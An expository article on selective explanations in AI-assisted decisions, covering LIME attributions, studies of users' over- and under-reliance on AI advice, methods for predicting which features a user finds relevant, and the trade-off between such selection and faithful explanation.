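# Selective explanations: showing users only the model's reasons they consider relevant

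## What a selective explanation is and what problem it addresses

A selective explanation shows people why an artificial intelligence (AI) model made a particular prediction. Many explanation tools score each part of the input by how much it pushed the model toward its answer, then list the highest-scoring parts. A selective explanation shows, or emphasises, only the parts on that list that a given user would consider when judging the case. So far, selective explanations have mainly been tested in AI-assisted decisions, where a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital.

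Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried the idea on film reviews. Their model labels a review positive or negative, and a person then decides whether the label is right. One review praises a song by the young Deanna Durbin as among the greatest performances of the century, but the model labelled it negative. Software highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the prediction, using blue for words that pushed toward positive and red for words that pushed toward negative. One participant saw red on words including "this" and "to", which don't indicate whether a critic liked a film. For another participant, the software had greyed those two out. That participant could still see that the words had counted in the model's calculation, but the colour stayed on words that looked more like opinions.

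The explanations on both screens had been selected, but the selection worked better for one reader than for the other. To make a selection, the software needs evidence of what a user would find relevant. Lai and colleagues collected it either from the person who would read the explanations (self-input) or from a panel of similar people whose judgments were used for every reader (panel input). On randomly drawn reviews, panel input led readers to accept fewer of the model's mistakes. The experiment with self-input did not show this reduction.

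"Selective" also describes work by Feng and Boyd-Graber, who trained a model to choose which combination of explanation types to show each user. A 2024 paper, also titled *Selective Explanations*, uses the term for a method that detects when a fast, approximate explainer has produced inaccurate scores and corrects them.

### Where the highlighted words come from

The coloured words are a feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it pushed the model toward its prediction. A feature is a part of the input, such as a word, a column in a table or a patch of an image. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of methods for computing the scores. Some delete or mask a word and measure the change in the output. Some use gradients, the rates at which small changes in the input change the output. Others use Shapley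 values from game theory to divide credit among the words. LIME, the method behind the film-review display, belongs to a family that fits a simple model to approximate the original one near the case being explained.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which works on any classifier without looking inside it. Given a review, LIME makes many copies, each keeping a random subset of the words, and records the model's output for each copy, such as the probability of "negative". It then fits a linear formula g, which adds up one weight for each word present, by minimizing the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. f(z) is the model's output for a copy, and π(z) is a closeness weight that shrinks as the copy departs from the original text, so the formula has to be accurate near this review but may be badly off elsewhere. LIME limits the number of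 words in the formula to keep it readable. The fitted weights are the words' scores. If copies that contain "to" tend to get a higher "negative" output than copies without it, "to" receives a weight toward negative, even if that makes little sense to a person.

The scores are an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the prediction. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether the explanation makes sense to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do what they want to do. Selecting by relevance makes a display more plausible almost by definition. It doesn't make the display more faithful, and it makes it less faithful if the designer deletes the words users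 consider irrelevant instead of greying them out.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the predictions rested on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. ("Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.) A person who sees this stops trusting the classifier despite its high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that users would judge single predictions the same way, by comparing the model's reasons with what they know about the subject and rejecting the answer when the reasons are bad.

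### Two ways of getting reliance wrong

To find out whether users do this, an experimenter has to count separately how often they agree with right predictions and with wrong ones. Lai and colleagues lay out the possibilities as follows.

| | AI prediction correct | AI prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User agrees | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| User disagrees | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

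Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong predictions that the user accepts, and under-reliance as the share of correct predictions that the user rejects. A user who accepts every prediction has 0% under-reliance but 100% over-reliance, so neither number means much without the other.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring under-reliance and over-reliance separately. In a task with two possible answers, the share of correct final decisions is p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o), where p is the model's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a new display makes users ten percentage points more likely to agree with it, whatever it predicts. Under-reliance falls by ten points, over-reliance rises by ten, and accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, although users are no better at spotting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate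 Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same point about highly accurate systems: users who follow every suggestion will do well, but their reliance is not appropriate because it does not depend on telling good advice from bad.

### What ordinary explanations do to reliance

Early studies seemed to show that explanations help, because people who saw a model's recommendation with an explanation decided more accurately than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in every study they tabulated, the model alone would have been more accurate than the person and model together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the model is this much more accurate, users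 can improve just by deferring to it, so the experiment can't distinguish good judgment from simply following the model.

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the influential words highlighted scored 88%. The highlights made little difference overall because they raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Written explanations produced the same pattern on the law-school questions. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the model's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal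 and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less.

By 2023 this had become the standard worry about explanations, and Lai and colleagues took it as their starting point. They concluded from earlier work that users do not engage with explanations. Reading an attribution critically takes effort, and people who lack the time or inclination tend to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. If so, a less cluttered display should help, because it takes less effort to read.

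Three experiments from 2026 can help check whether the worry still holds, now mostly for explanations that language models write in full sentences. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The problems were too hard for most of the participants to solve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and they could open the source documents with one click.

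| Experiment | Explanation shown | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Mishra and colleagues | None | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| | Reasons for the advice | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Warren and colleagues | None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
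| | Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| | Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

In all three experiments, acceptance of wrong advice was two to four percentage points higher when an explanation simply supported the AI's answer. None of these increases is convincing alone. Mishra and colleagues found no significant change in how often people overrode bad advice, Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation type on reliance, and Palod and colleagues had only 25 people per condition, so each percentage rests on about a hundred judgments of wrong answers. Acceptance of correct advice also rose. In the exam experiment it rose by much more than acceptance of wrong advice, so participants' judgments became somewhat more accurate overall (58.3% against 53.8%). A cautious reading is that ordinary explanations make people agree with the AI more, whether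 the advice is right or wrong, and have not made them catch more errors. In the used-car experiment, the extra agreement raised correct decisions by about three percentage points, about what the formula above predicts.

The fact-checking result is the main evidence on the other side. Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both source documents for every claim, and they accepted far fewer wrong verdicts than the people in the other two experiments. Some of that difference may come from the response options, since the alternative to using the AI's verdict was "do more research", which was an easy way to decline. But the result suggests that over-reliance shrinks when people can check for themselves and do so. Having the evidence on the screen is evidently not enough, because Bansal and colleagues' participants had the whole beer review in front of them and still over-relied on the AI.

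The two displays that gave users some reason for doubt had the lowest over-reliance in their experiments, although the uncertainty explanations' advantage may be noise. A selective explanation gives no arguments against the answer, but it can remove the colour from bad arguments for it.

### How people select reasons

The idea that a good explanation leaves things out comes from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology and complained that builders of explanation software mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. One of his central findings was that people rarely give or expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes "in a biased manner". He cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash whose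 full causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, which nobody would recite if asked why the driver died.

People follow rules when they choose which causes to mention in an explanation. The psychologists Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people select the conditions that were abnormal. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its seals were faulty, but it also could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it is a useless explanation. The usefulness of an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained why a schoolboy named George had assaulted someone, and they chose different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about George or about the fight.

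Irrelevant reasons, such as the highlighted words "this" and "to", can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases, as though those facts had diluted the useful information. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random. People normally assume that whoever tells them something has a reason for mentioning it, and they may well assume that a word highlighted in red is relevant too.

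Lai and colleagues apply these findings using a distinction from the psychologist Malle, who holds that explaining involves two processes, gathering reasons and communicating them with attention to the impression they make. Methods like LIME only gather reasons, and selective explanations attempt to add the communication. The psychology does not settle which rule the software should use to select reasons. For the film reviews, Lai and colleagues chose relevance to the task over abnormality. An engineer looking for faults in the same model would want the opposite display, with "this" and "to" highlighted and the sensible words greyed out.

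This research fits awkwardly with the goal of catching wrong predictions. People seldom choose which reasons to mention in order to help the listener find their mistakes, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that human-like explanations may conflict with that goal. For the Durbin review, a human-like selection happens to help, because greying out "this" and "to" removes support from a wrong verdict. But the same rule would grey out "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier's explanation, and that was the word that exposed the classifier's flaw.

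## Deciding whose judgment counts and how to ask for it

An engineer and a film-goer want different things from the same explanation, so a designer has to choose a goal for the selection before asking anyone for input. Lai and colleagues took three possible goals from the psychology of explanation.

| Goal | Reasons to emphasise | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Those the user would weigh in judging the case | Reading film reviews | Which words matter for judging this review? |
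| Abnormality | Those the user would find surprising | Debugging a model | Which features should the model not be using? |
| Changeability | Those the user could act on | A refused loan | Which features could you change, and which most easily? |

What counts as relevant depends on the user's task. For an auditor checking whether a model that predicts reoffending is biased, the relevant inputs are race, gender and anything that might stand in for them, such as a zip code.

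Ribeiro and colleagues tried something close to selection by abnormality with their newsgroup classifier. They recruited online workers with no expertise in machine learning, showed them ten posts with the ten most influential words in each, and asked which words the classifier should stop using. They then retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice with new people. The original classifier correctly labeled only 57.3% of a separate collection of religious and atheist web pages, and the retrained versions did better. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. A sales analyst might want surprising reasons too, hoping to learn something new, but selecting them is harder because the software also has to check that the surprising pattern is real.

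How easily a feature can be changed matters when the reader is the person the decision is about. For a refused loan applicant, making fewer credit enquiries is easier than greatly increasing their income. The usual tool is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the applicant's details that would reverse the decision. The size of a change is commonly measured as Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ, where xᵢ is the applicant's current value for feature i, x′ᵢ is the proposed value and rangeᵢ is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values. By this measure, changing income by a tenth of its range is as easy as changing the loan amount by a tenth of its range. Multiplying each term by a weight for how hard that feature is to change would fix this if someone could supply the weights.

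### Whose judgment to use

For changeability, the weights probably have to come from the applicant. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, began with a pilot in which 20 online workers imagined being refused a loan. They chose between two ways of getting it approved, one with the smaller raw change and one with the smaller change under weights the researchers had set. Participants chose the weighted option only 36.29% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Contrary to the researchers' weights, one participant preferred moving from a private-sector job to a government job over borrowing less.

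In the main study, 41 people made 25 such choices, this time with weights based on the pilot participants' rankings. Most picked the weighted option between 40% and 60% of the time, so other people's judgments predicted their choices hardly better than chance. Choudhury and colleagues then estimated each person's own weights from these choices. In a second session, participants preferred the option that was best by their own weights 80.2% of the time. They also had limits that no weighting would capture. One ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because they said it would mean changing jobs. Many participants came from student mailing lists and personal contacts, and none was applying for a real loan, but the gap between 80% and roughly half is large. It supports Lai and colleagues' earlier suspicion that a panel might be of little use for changeability.

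Each of the 41 participants spent about two hours on the study, which few banks could ask of every refused applicant. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, suggest quicker ways of asking. Applicants can sort features into those they can and can't change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. But when applicants rule out features, the software may have little left to suggest. Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could change some or all of four features: income, savings, and the size and duration of the loan. When applicants could change all four, a search through the possible changes found a realistic route to approval for 95.9% of them. This fell to 53.9% with two changeable features and 22% with one. Asking is still worthwhile, since advice is useless to an applicant who can't follow it,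 but a lender who asks should expect to have no good answer for many people.

Self-input takes less work when people are judging words in film reviews, but participants who gave it still found the experiment more mentally demanding than those who didn't. It also creates a fairness problem, because the quality of input varies with people's expertise and spare time, and those with less of either are likely to get less useful explanations.

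Panel input spares readers from having to say what they consider relevant. Lai and colleagues used a panel of about 40 participants from their earlier experiment and decided whether each word was relevant by majority vote. This input accompanied the fall in over-reliance seen with randomly drawn reviews. A panel makes sense if people largely agree about what matters, and the newsgroup experiment suggests that for words they often do. Of the 200 or so words that participants chose to delete, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 68 by all of them.

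People agree easily when the words are names and message headers, and high average agreement can hide a group that sees things differently. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had 744 people label short texts and mark the words that supported their label. The participants were split equally into six groups by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Two of the three sets of texts were reviews, including one of sentences from film reviews. Even when all six groups gave a sentence the same label, they marked different words, and in the reviews the younger Black participants' choices had the least in common with everyone else's. Some of the difference must be individual, but only one person from each group marked any given sentence, so the study can't show how much two members of the same group would have disagreed.

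A majority vote overrides minority views in either case. If only a fifth of the panel considers a word relevant, the vote marks it as irrelevant for every reader. Lai and colleagues also worry that a developer could deliberately choose an unrepresentative panel.

Neither self-input nor a panel of similar people helps much if the users don't know what matters. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, which analysed responses from 698 participants in a survey they ran in 2022. Each participant read about one of six automated decisions: a refused loan, a driving app's forecast of a late arrival, a good or bad medical result, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of the decision. Some listed every cause, and others gave only a few, such as what the applicant would have needed to get the loan.

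When participants wrote down the reasons for their rankings, 135 of them (19.3%) referred to particular features. They tended to like explanations that cited features they already believed were important, more so for simple decisions than for medical ones. Employment and annual income each came up 17 times in the loan scenario, and browsing history came up 53 times across the two film scenarios. The two medical scenarios together produced only 22 mentions of any feature. Participants volunteered these remarks, so someone who didn't mention blood pressure may still have thought it important. But people in the medical scenarios also rated themselves as less able to make sense of the information, which fits the idea that they had fewer expectations for an explanation to match.

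The survey measured which explanations people liked, not whether they made better decisions. Ahn and colleagues caution that people may favour explanations that reinforce mistaken beliefs. Their participants also ranked the complete explanation highest overall, which counts against hiding reasons altogether. The exception was the refused loan, where participants preferred the explanation of what would have changed the outcome and a comparison with someone who had got the loan, as one would expect from people who want something they can act on.

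Domain experts are the natural source of input for a medical display. Lai and colleagues recommend experts for such tasks but did not test them. They believe their selective explanations could expose errors because ordinary people have sound intuitions about film reviews. The same people might well pick out the wrong symptoms. But if experts choose the features, a lay reader may not understand why those features matter.

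### How to ask

In the self-input experiment, participants gave their judgments on ten sample reviews. The open-ended group read each review and typed in the words they considered important for judging it. The critique-based group saw the words the model had relied on and clicked "agree" or "disagree" for each one. One sample review recommended a science-fiction film as something to laugh at, and the model's words included "cheesy", "annoying" and "fun", but also "was" and "movie".

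Members of the critique-based group marked an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, while members of the open-ended group named 11.1, or about one new word per review. The open-ended group also neglected negative words. Its ten most common choices included "masterpiece", "good" and "amazing" but nothing that would indicate a bad review, whereas the critique-based group's top ten included "annoying", "waste" and "worst". Because the open-ended group's input was poorer, the software later trained on it often greyed out "best" and "like".

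Some of this gap may be due to the text box rather than to open-ended questions. Participants in the study by Jakobsen and colleagues also chose words freely, but they marked them directly in the text and were told to mark all the evidence for their label. They marked about 30% of the words in the film-review sentences. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because those were single sentences and not whole reviews, but they suggest that a better interface would have got more from the open-ended group.

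Critique-based input has weaknesses too. It covers only words that the model already uses, so people can't point out a word it has overlooked. This is the lesser problem, because the final display can only show reasons the model used. The bigger problem is that "disagree" is ambiguous. Lai and colleagues noticed that people tended to reject words that pointed against the review's overall verdict. For example, someone might click "disagree" for "annoying" in a favourable review, even though the word is obviously relevant to whether the critic liked the film. The researchers therefore did not treat these answers as evidence of irrelevance when they trained their software. Even so, "bad" and "not" were among the ten words that the critique-based version greyed out most often.

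Open-ended questions work better when there are few features to consider. A loan applicant can sort four features without prompting, and Budde and colleagues favour asking before the software makes a recommendation. Asking first prevents the software from proposing something impossible and avoids repeated rounds of feedback, which tire people and may raise privacy concerns. The vocabulary of film reviews is much too large to sort this way. Critique may also be better for debugging, since people would probably struggle to name features a model shouldn't use until they had seen some that it does use.

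With either method, Lai and colleagues advise asking for rough answers, such as a selection or a ranking, because people don't usually think about reasons in exact quantities. The loan study shows that a designer who needs numbers can still get them by having people choose between pairs of options and calculating the weights from their choices.

### Which cases to ask about

People will only judge a few sample cases, so those cases should contain features that will come up again. Lai and colleagues chose their ten reviews from a pool of 500 using SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published together with LIME. SP-LIME first runs LIME on every review in the pool, which gives word j in review i a weight Wᵢⱼ. The word's importance across the pool is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), so a word scores highly if it influences many predictions. SP-LIME then picks the review whose explanation has the highest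 total importance, and keeps adding the review that contributes the most importance from words not yet covered until it has ten.

Suppose "waste" has an importance of 3, "cast" and "superb" have 2 each, and "plot" has 1. A review whose explanation contains "waste" and "cast" scores 5 and is picked first. A review with "waste" and "plot" would score 4 on its own, but it now adds only 1 because "waste" is already covered. A review with just "superb" adds 2, so it is picked before that one. Finding the best set of reviews would take too much computation for a large pool, but this step-by-step method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the importance that the best set would cover.

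In the newsgroup experiment, participants removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME picked the posts and 157 when the posts were random. The classifiers also improved more with SP-LIME.

However, SP-LIME looks for words that often influence the model's predictions, regardless of whether those predictions are right. The model had labelled eight of the ten sample reviews correctly, close to its overall accuracy of 85.2%, so participants saw only two wrong predictions while giving input. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the input less useful for exposing errors. For debugging, they suggest prioritising cases that the model got wrong or on which it disagreed with the person.

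## Predicting which features a user would find relevant and showing only those

Ten sample reviews contain only a small part of film critics' vocabulary. Someone who has marked "excellent" and "waste" as relevant may next see a review whose highlighted words are "superb" and "tedious". The software then has to predict from the earlier marks whether this person would find the new words relevant. Lai and colleagues used a belief prediction model for this, which is separate from the model that labels the reviews and far smaller.

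### The 2023 method step by step

1. The user judges ten sample reviews, which gives the software a list of words this person considers relevant.
2. The software draws the same number of words at random from those the user did not select in the sample reviews, and treats them as irrelevant.
3. It looks up a vector, a row of 100 numbers, for each word on both lists.
4. It fits a logistic regression that predicts from a word's vector whether the user would call the word relevant.
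5. When a new review comes in, LIME scores its words, and the software highlights the ten distinct words with the largest scores wherever they occur.
6. The logistic regression judges each of the ten, and the software greys out those it predicts the user would call irrelevant.

The software repeats steps 1 to 4 for every participant when it uses self-input, so each has a personal model. With panel input, it trains one model on the panel's majority vote and uses that model for every reader.

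The vectors come from GloVe, a ready-made table that researchers at Stanford University published in 2014. The vectors reflect which words tend to occur near one another in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. "Superb" lies close to "excellent", so a mark on one can carry over to the other. The software ignores words missing from the table.

The logistic regression turns a vector into a probability:

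P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β₁₀₀v₁₀₀))

Here v₁ to v₁₀₀ are the word's GloVe numbers, and the software learns the weights β₁ to β₁₀₀ and the constant b from the user's marks. The sum in the brackets can be any number, and the formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 3 gives 0.95, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The usual cut-off is 0.5, and words below it count as irrelevant.

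Lai and colleagues chose logistic regression, a simple model, because they had only about 100 labels from each user. A large neural network could fit 100 labels perfectly and still predict poorly for new words. Even logistic regression has 101 parameters to learn here, so it depends heavily on GloVe having already grouped similar words together.

The open-ended group provided much less training data. Each member's words, plus an equal number of random negatives, came to about 22 training examples, compared with about 104 per member in the critique-based group.

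The random draw in step 2 is called negative sampling. The open-ended group needed it because people who type in relevant words never name irrelevant ones. The critique-based group did click "disagree" on some words, but those clicks were ambiguous. If the software treated a rejected "annoying" as irrelevant, it would learn to grey out that word, and probably "irritating" and "tedious", in every later review. Random words are safer because most words in a review don't indicate whether the critic liked the film. Some of the words drawn will still be relevant, since a user who types one word per review leaves many relevant words unselected.

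### An invented review

The following review and all its numbers are invented. The critic liked the film, but the AI model has labelled the review negative.

> This film starts slow and the plot is thin, so I was ready to be bored. Then the lead begins to sing. Her voice is superb, the last scene is moving, and I loved the ending, which is a delight.

| Highlighted word | LIME score | Predicted relevance | Final display |
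|---|---|---|---|
| bored | 0.21 toward negative | 0.88 | Red |
| superb | 0.19 toward positive | 0.95 | Blue |
| loved | 0.15 toward positive | 0.93 | Blue |
| slow | 0.14 toward negative | 0.71 | Red |
| delight | 0.11 toward positive | 0.90 | Blue |
| this | 0.09 toward negative | 0.04 | Grey |
| thin | 0.08 toward negative | 0.58 | Pale red |
| to | 0.07 toward negative | 0.03 | Grey |
| moving | 0.07 toward positive | 0.66 | Pale blue |
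| was | 0.06 toward negative | 0.08 | Grey |

The original explanation has six red words with a combined score of 0.65 and four blue words with a combined score of 0.52. The software greys out three red filler words, which leaves three red words with a combined score of 0.43, less than that of the blue words. The displayed label is still "negative", but most of the coloured words now support the correct answer.

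Two of the words show how fragile the prediction is. GloVe has a single vector for "thin", which mixes thin plots with thin ice and thin slices of bread, so the word barely passes. A slightly different set of marks could have turned it grey. "Bored" passes easily, although the critic only expected to be bored and ended up delighted. The belief prediction model judges words without their sentences, so it can't distinguish expecting to be bored from being bored.

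### When the software greys out "not"

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a word plays the same role everywhere. The words that the software greyed out most often in the self-input experiment show the problems this assumption can cause.

| Type of input | Ten words greyed out most often |
|---|---|
| Open-ended | this, not, is, movie, no, best, like, and, cast, story |
| Critique-based | this, is, movie, no, cast, and, story, her, not, bad |

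Eight words appear on both lists. Six ("this", "is", "movie", "and", "cast" and "story") are good choices to grey out, since they express no opinion. The other two are "not" and "no", which can reverse the meaning of whatever follows. The lists don't include rates, and common words have more chances to appear on them. But each participant's model gives a word the same relevance every time, so "not" was either always or never grey for a given person. To rank this high, it must have been grey for a good number of people.

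This probably happens because few people asked for words that matter in a film review would type "not". The word is also common, so a random draw from the unselected words will often include it, and GloVe places it near other grammatical words that, unlike "not", are filler.

"Bad" is more surprising, because people say they look for words like it. One possible cause is the sample review of the science-fiction film. Its list of words to judge included "bad", but the critic had used the word to say that the acting was *not* bad. A participant could reasonably click "disagree" there, which left "bad" unselected and possibly available for the random draw. If it was drawn, the software would then grey it out even in "the acting is bad".

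For the invented sentence "The acting is not good", an ordinary explanation might show "not" in red and "good" in blue, so a reader can combine the two. If selection turns "not" grey, the only coloured word is praise. Someone who reads the whole sentence will still understand it, but selection is meant to help people who don't want to study every word, and it could mislead them. They lose one of the best reasons to agree with the AI model when it correctly labels the review negative, which can increase under-reliance. They also lose a clue to the mistake when the model wrongly labels the review positive, which can increase over-reliance.

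Greying out one word can also change how important the word beside it seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 100 online workers saw sentences from Wikipedia with words coloured by importance. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI model. Their ratings depended partly on the colour of the neighbouring words, even when the colours were random. Within a common phrase, a strongly coloured word on the left could make the next word seem more important, while an unrelated neighbour could make it seem less important. With real importance scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead. It is therefore hard to predict whether a grey "not" makes "good" look more or less important, but people clearly don't judge the two words independently.

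Lai and colleagues suggest replacing GloVe with contextual word vectors, which a language model calculates from the whole sentence. "Bad" would then have one vector in "the acting is bad" and another in "not bad at all". But these vectors are usually much longer, and the software would still have only about 100 labels to learn from. A simpler fix would be to keep a short list of negations that the software never greys out, or to treat "not good" as a single feature. Lai and colleagues did not test any of these changes.

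All this evidence comes from the self-input experiment. Lai and colleagues give no such list for the panel's model, which was the one in use when over-reliance fell. That model learned from the critique-based group's judgments and ignores context in the same way, so it may well grey out "not" too. If it does, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit on randomly drawn film reviews. A long review usually contains several opinion words, so greying out one negation matters less there than in a one-sentence medical note such as "no sign of infection".

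### Hiding, greying out or adding a highlight

Lai and colleagues describe three ways to display the result. The software can remove the highlight from irrelevant words. It can keep those words visible but mark them differently, with grey or a wavy underline. Or it can leave the original explanation alone and add a second highlight to the relevant words. They tested only the grey marking in their experiments.

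The argument for greying out features instead of hiding them is that people can notice and correct a bad choice. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) make this argument about summaries in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*. When a summary leaves out something important, readers can't tell unless they read the original. Their alternative keeps the whole text on the page and prints the less important words in a lighter but still legible grey.

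Their software also chooses what to fade differently, by shortening each sentence in stages. The earlier it cuts a word, the lighter the grey. The darkest words have to form a grammatical sentence that keeps as much of the original meaning as possible. The requirement to preserve meaning should protect negations, which grammar alone would not, because "the acting is good" is still grammatical after "not" is cut. A belief prediction model that scores words one at a time has no such requirement. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this display to one that faded words by how common they were, and they answered reading-comprehension questions more efficiently with it.

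Greyed-out text only helps if people look at it, however. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with 22 legal experts who saw a demonstration of the same software. Some wanted to know which words it had faded and why. Others looked forward to skimming, and one said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading". The demonstration used computing research papers, so these were first impressions, not experience with legal work. But a reader who skips the grey text will miss much of what a reader of a summary would miss.

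Fading some words may also make the others look more important. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people's ratings of a word in a sentiment explanation depended on both its colour and its rank among the highlighted words. But Jacovi and colleagues found no significant effect of rank in their experiment with random colours. If the effect is real, "superb" in the invented review would look somewhat more important after selection, although its score hasn't changed.

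### Is a selective explanation still faithful?

The main objection to selection is that an explanation should report why the model gave its answer. Software that drops reasons because they would look odd to the user makes the model seem more sensible than it is. Lai and colleagues accept that there is a tension, but reply that researchers disagree about whether explanations must always be perfectly faithful, and that an imperfect one can still help people make sense of a model. They say selection should keep people from being overwhelmed, not deceive them, and that users should control what they see. For work where faithfulness is critical, such as debugging, they recommend adding highlights to the full explanation.

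LIME's display is already selective, but it shows the ten words with the largest scores, so the words it drops mattered least to the approximation. Selecting by relevance can remove even the word with the largest score, as it would with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

How serious the objection is depends on the display.

| Display | What the reader can still learn about the model | Main cost |
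|---|---|---|
| Hide irrelevant words | Only the reasons that the user would probably accept | No sign that anything is missing |
| Grey them out | Which words counted, but not in which direction | Readers may skip the grey words |
| Add a second highlight | Everything in the original explanation | At least as cluttered as the original |

Hiding words fails the test because the remaining words can support the opposite label. Participants who critiqued the model's words had read in their instructions that the label depends on which side has more support. In the invented review, hiding "this", "to" and "was" leaves 0.43 for negative and 0.52 for positive, so by that rule the label should be "positive", but the system still shows "negative". A user might correctly reject the label for this reason but would misunderstand how the model works.

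Grey is a reasonable compromise for someone who has to judge a review but doesn't need to understand the model. The grey words show that something else contributed to the label. A designer could recover most of the lost information by letting users click a grey word to see its original colour, which would also give them the control that Lai and colleagues ask for. The second highlight fully resolves the objection but defeats much of the purpose of selecting, which was to give people less to read. It suits engineers and auditors, who have the time and who need to know everything the model used.

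The words people find relevant are sometimes also the words a model relies on. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, masked words in film-review sentences and in much longer news articles, and measured how far language models' confidence in their answers fell. Masking words that people had picked as evidence often reduced confidence faster than masking the words that standard attribution methods ranked highest. Those methods gave a lot of weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. The comparison somewhat favours the human-picked words, because Brandl and Eberle tested which of them had the most effect and masked those first.

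More importantly, they included only texts that the models had classified correctly. A model that classifies a text correctly has often used sensible evidence, but when it is wrong, the words people would choose are likely to be ones it should have used and didn't. Users most need the explanation in those cases, so the results are not very reassuring.

### Modelling what readers do with an explanation

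A belief prediction model predicts which features a person would accept as relevant, but not what the person will conclude from seeing them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled this later step in *CoAX*, though for tables of numbers rather than text. Their participants saw a few facts about a case, such as a wine's alcohol and sulphates, and guessed which of two labels an AI model had given it.

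In an initial study, 20 students were asked to think aloud. Those who saw signed scores, which show both the size and the direction of each feature's influence, all took roughly the same approach, adding up the evidence on each side and usually starting with the longest bars. Students who saw only the size used several strategies. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important features. Others looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, which is a mistake because a feature's influence depends on its value.

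CoAX turns each strategy into a formula. For adding up, it is

P(label 1) = σ(ζ × Σ aᵣyᵣ)

where aᵣ is the size of feature r's influence, yᵣ is +1 if it favours label 1 and −1 if it favours label 2, and ζ is how strongly the person responds to the total. σ is the same squeezing function as in the logistic regression above. If the display doesn't show the direction, CoAX estimates it from remembered cases. A remembered case counts in proportion to e^(−αd + A), where d is its distance from the current case, α is the person's sensitivity to distance, and A falls as the memory gets older.

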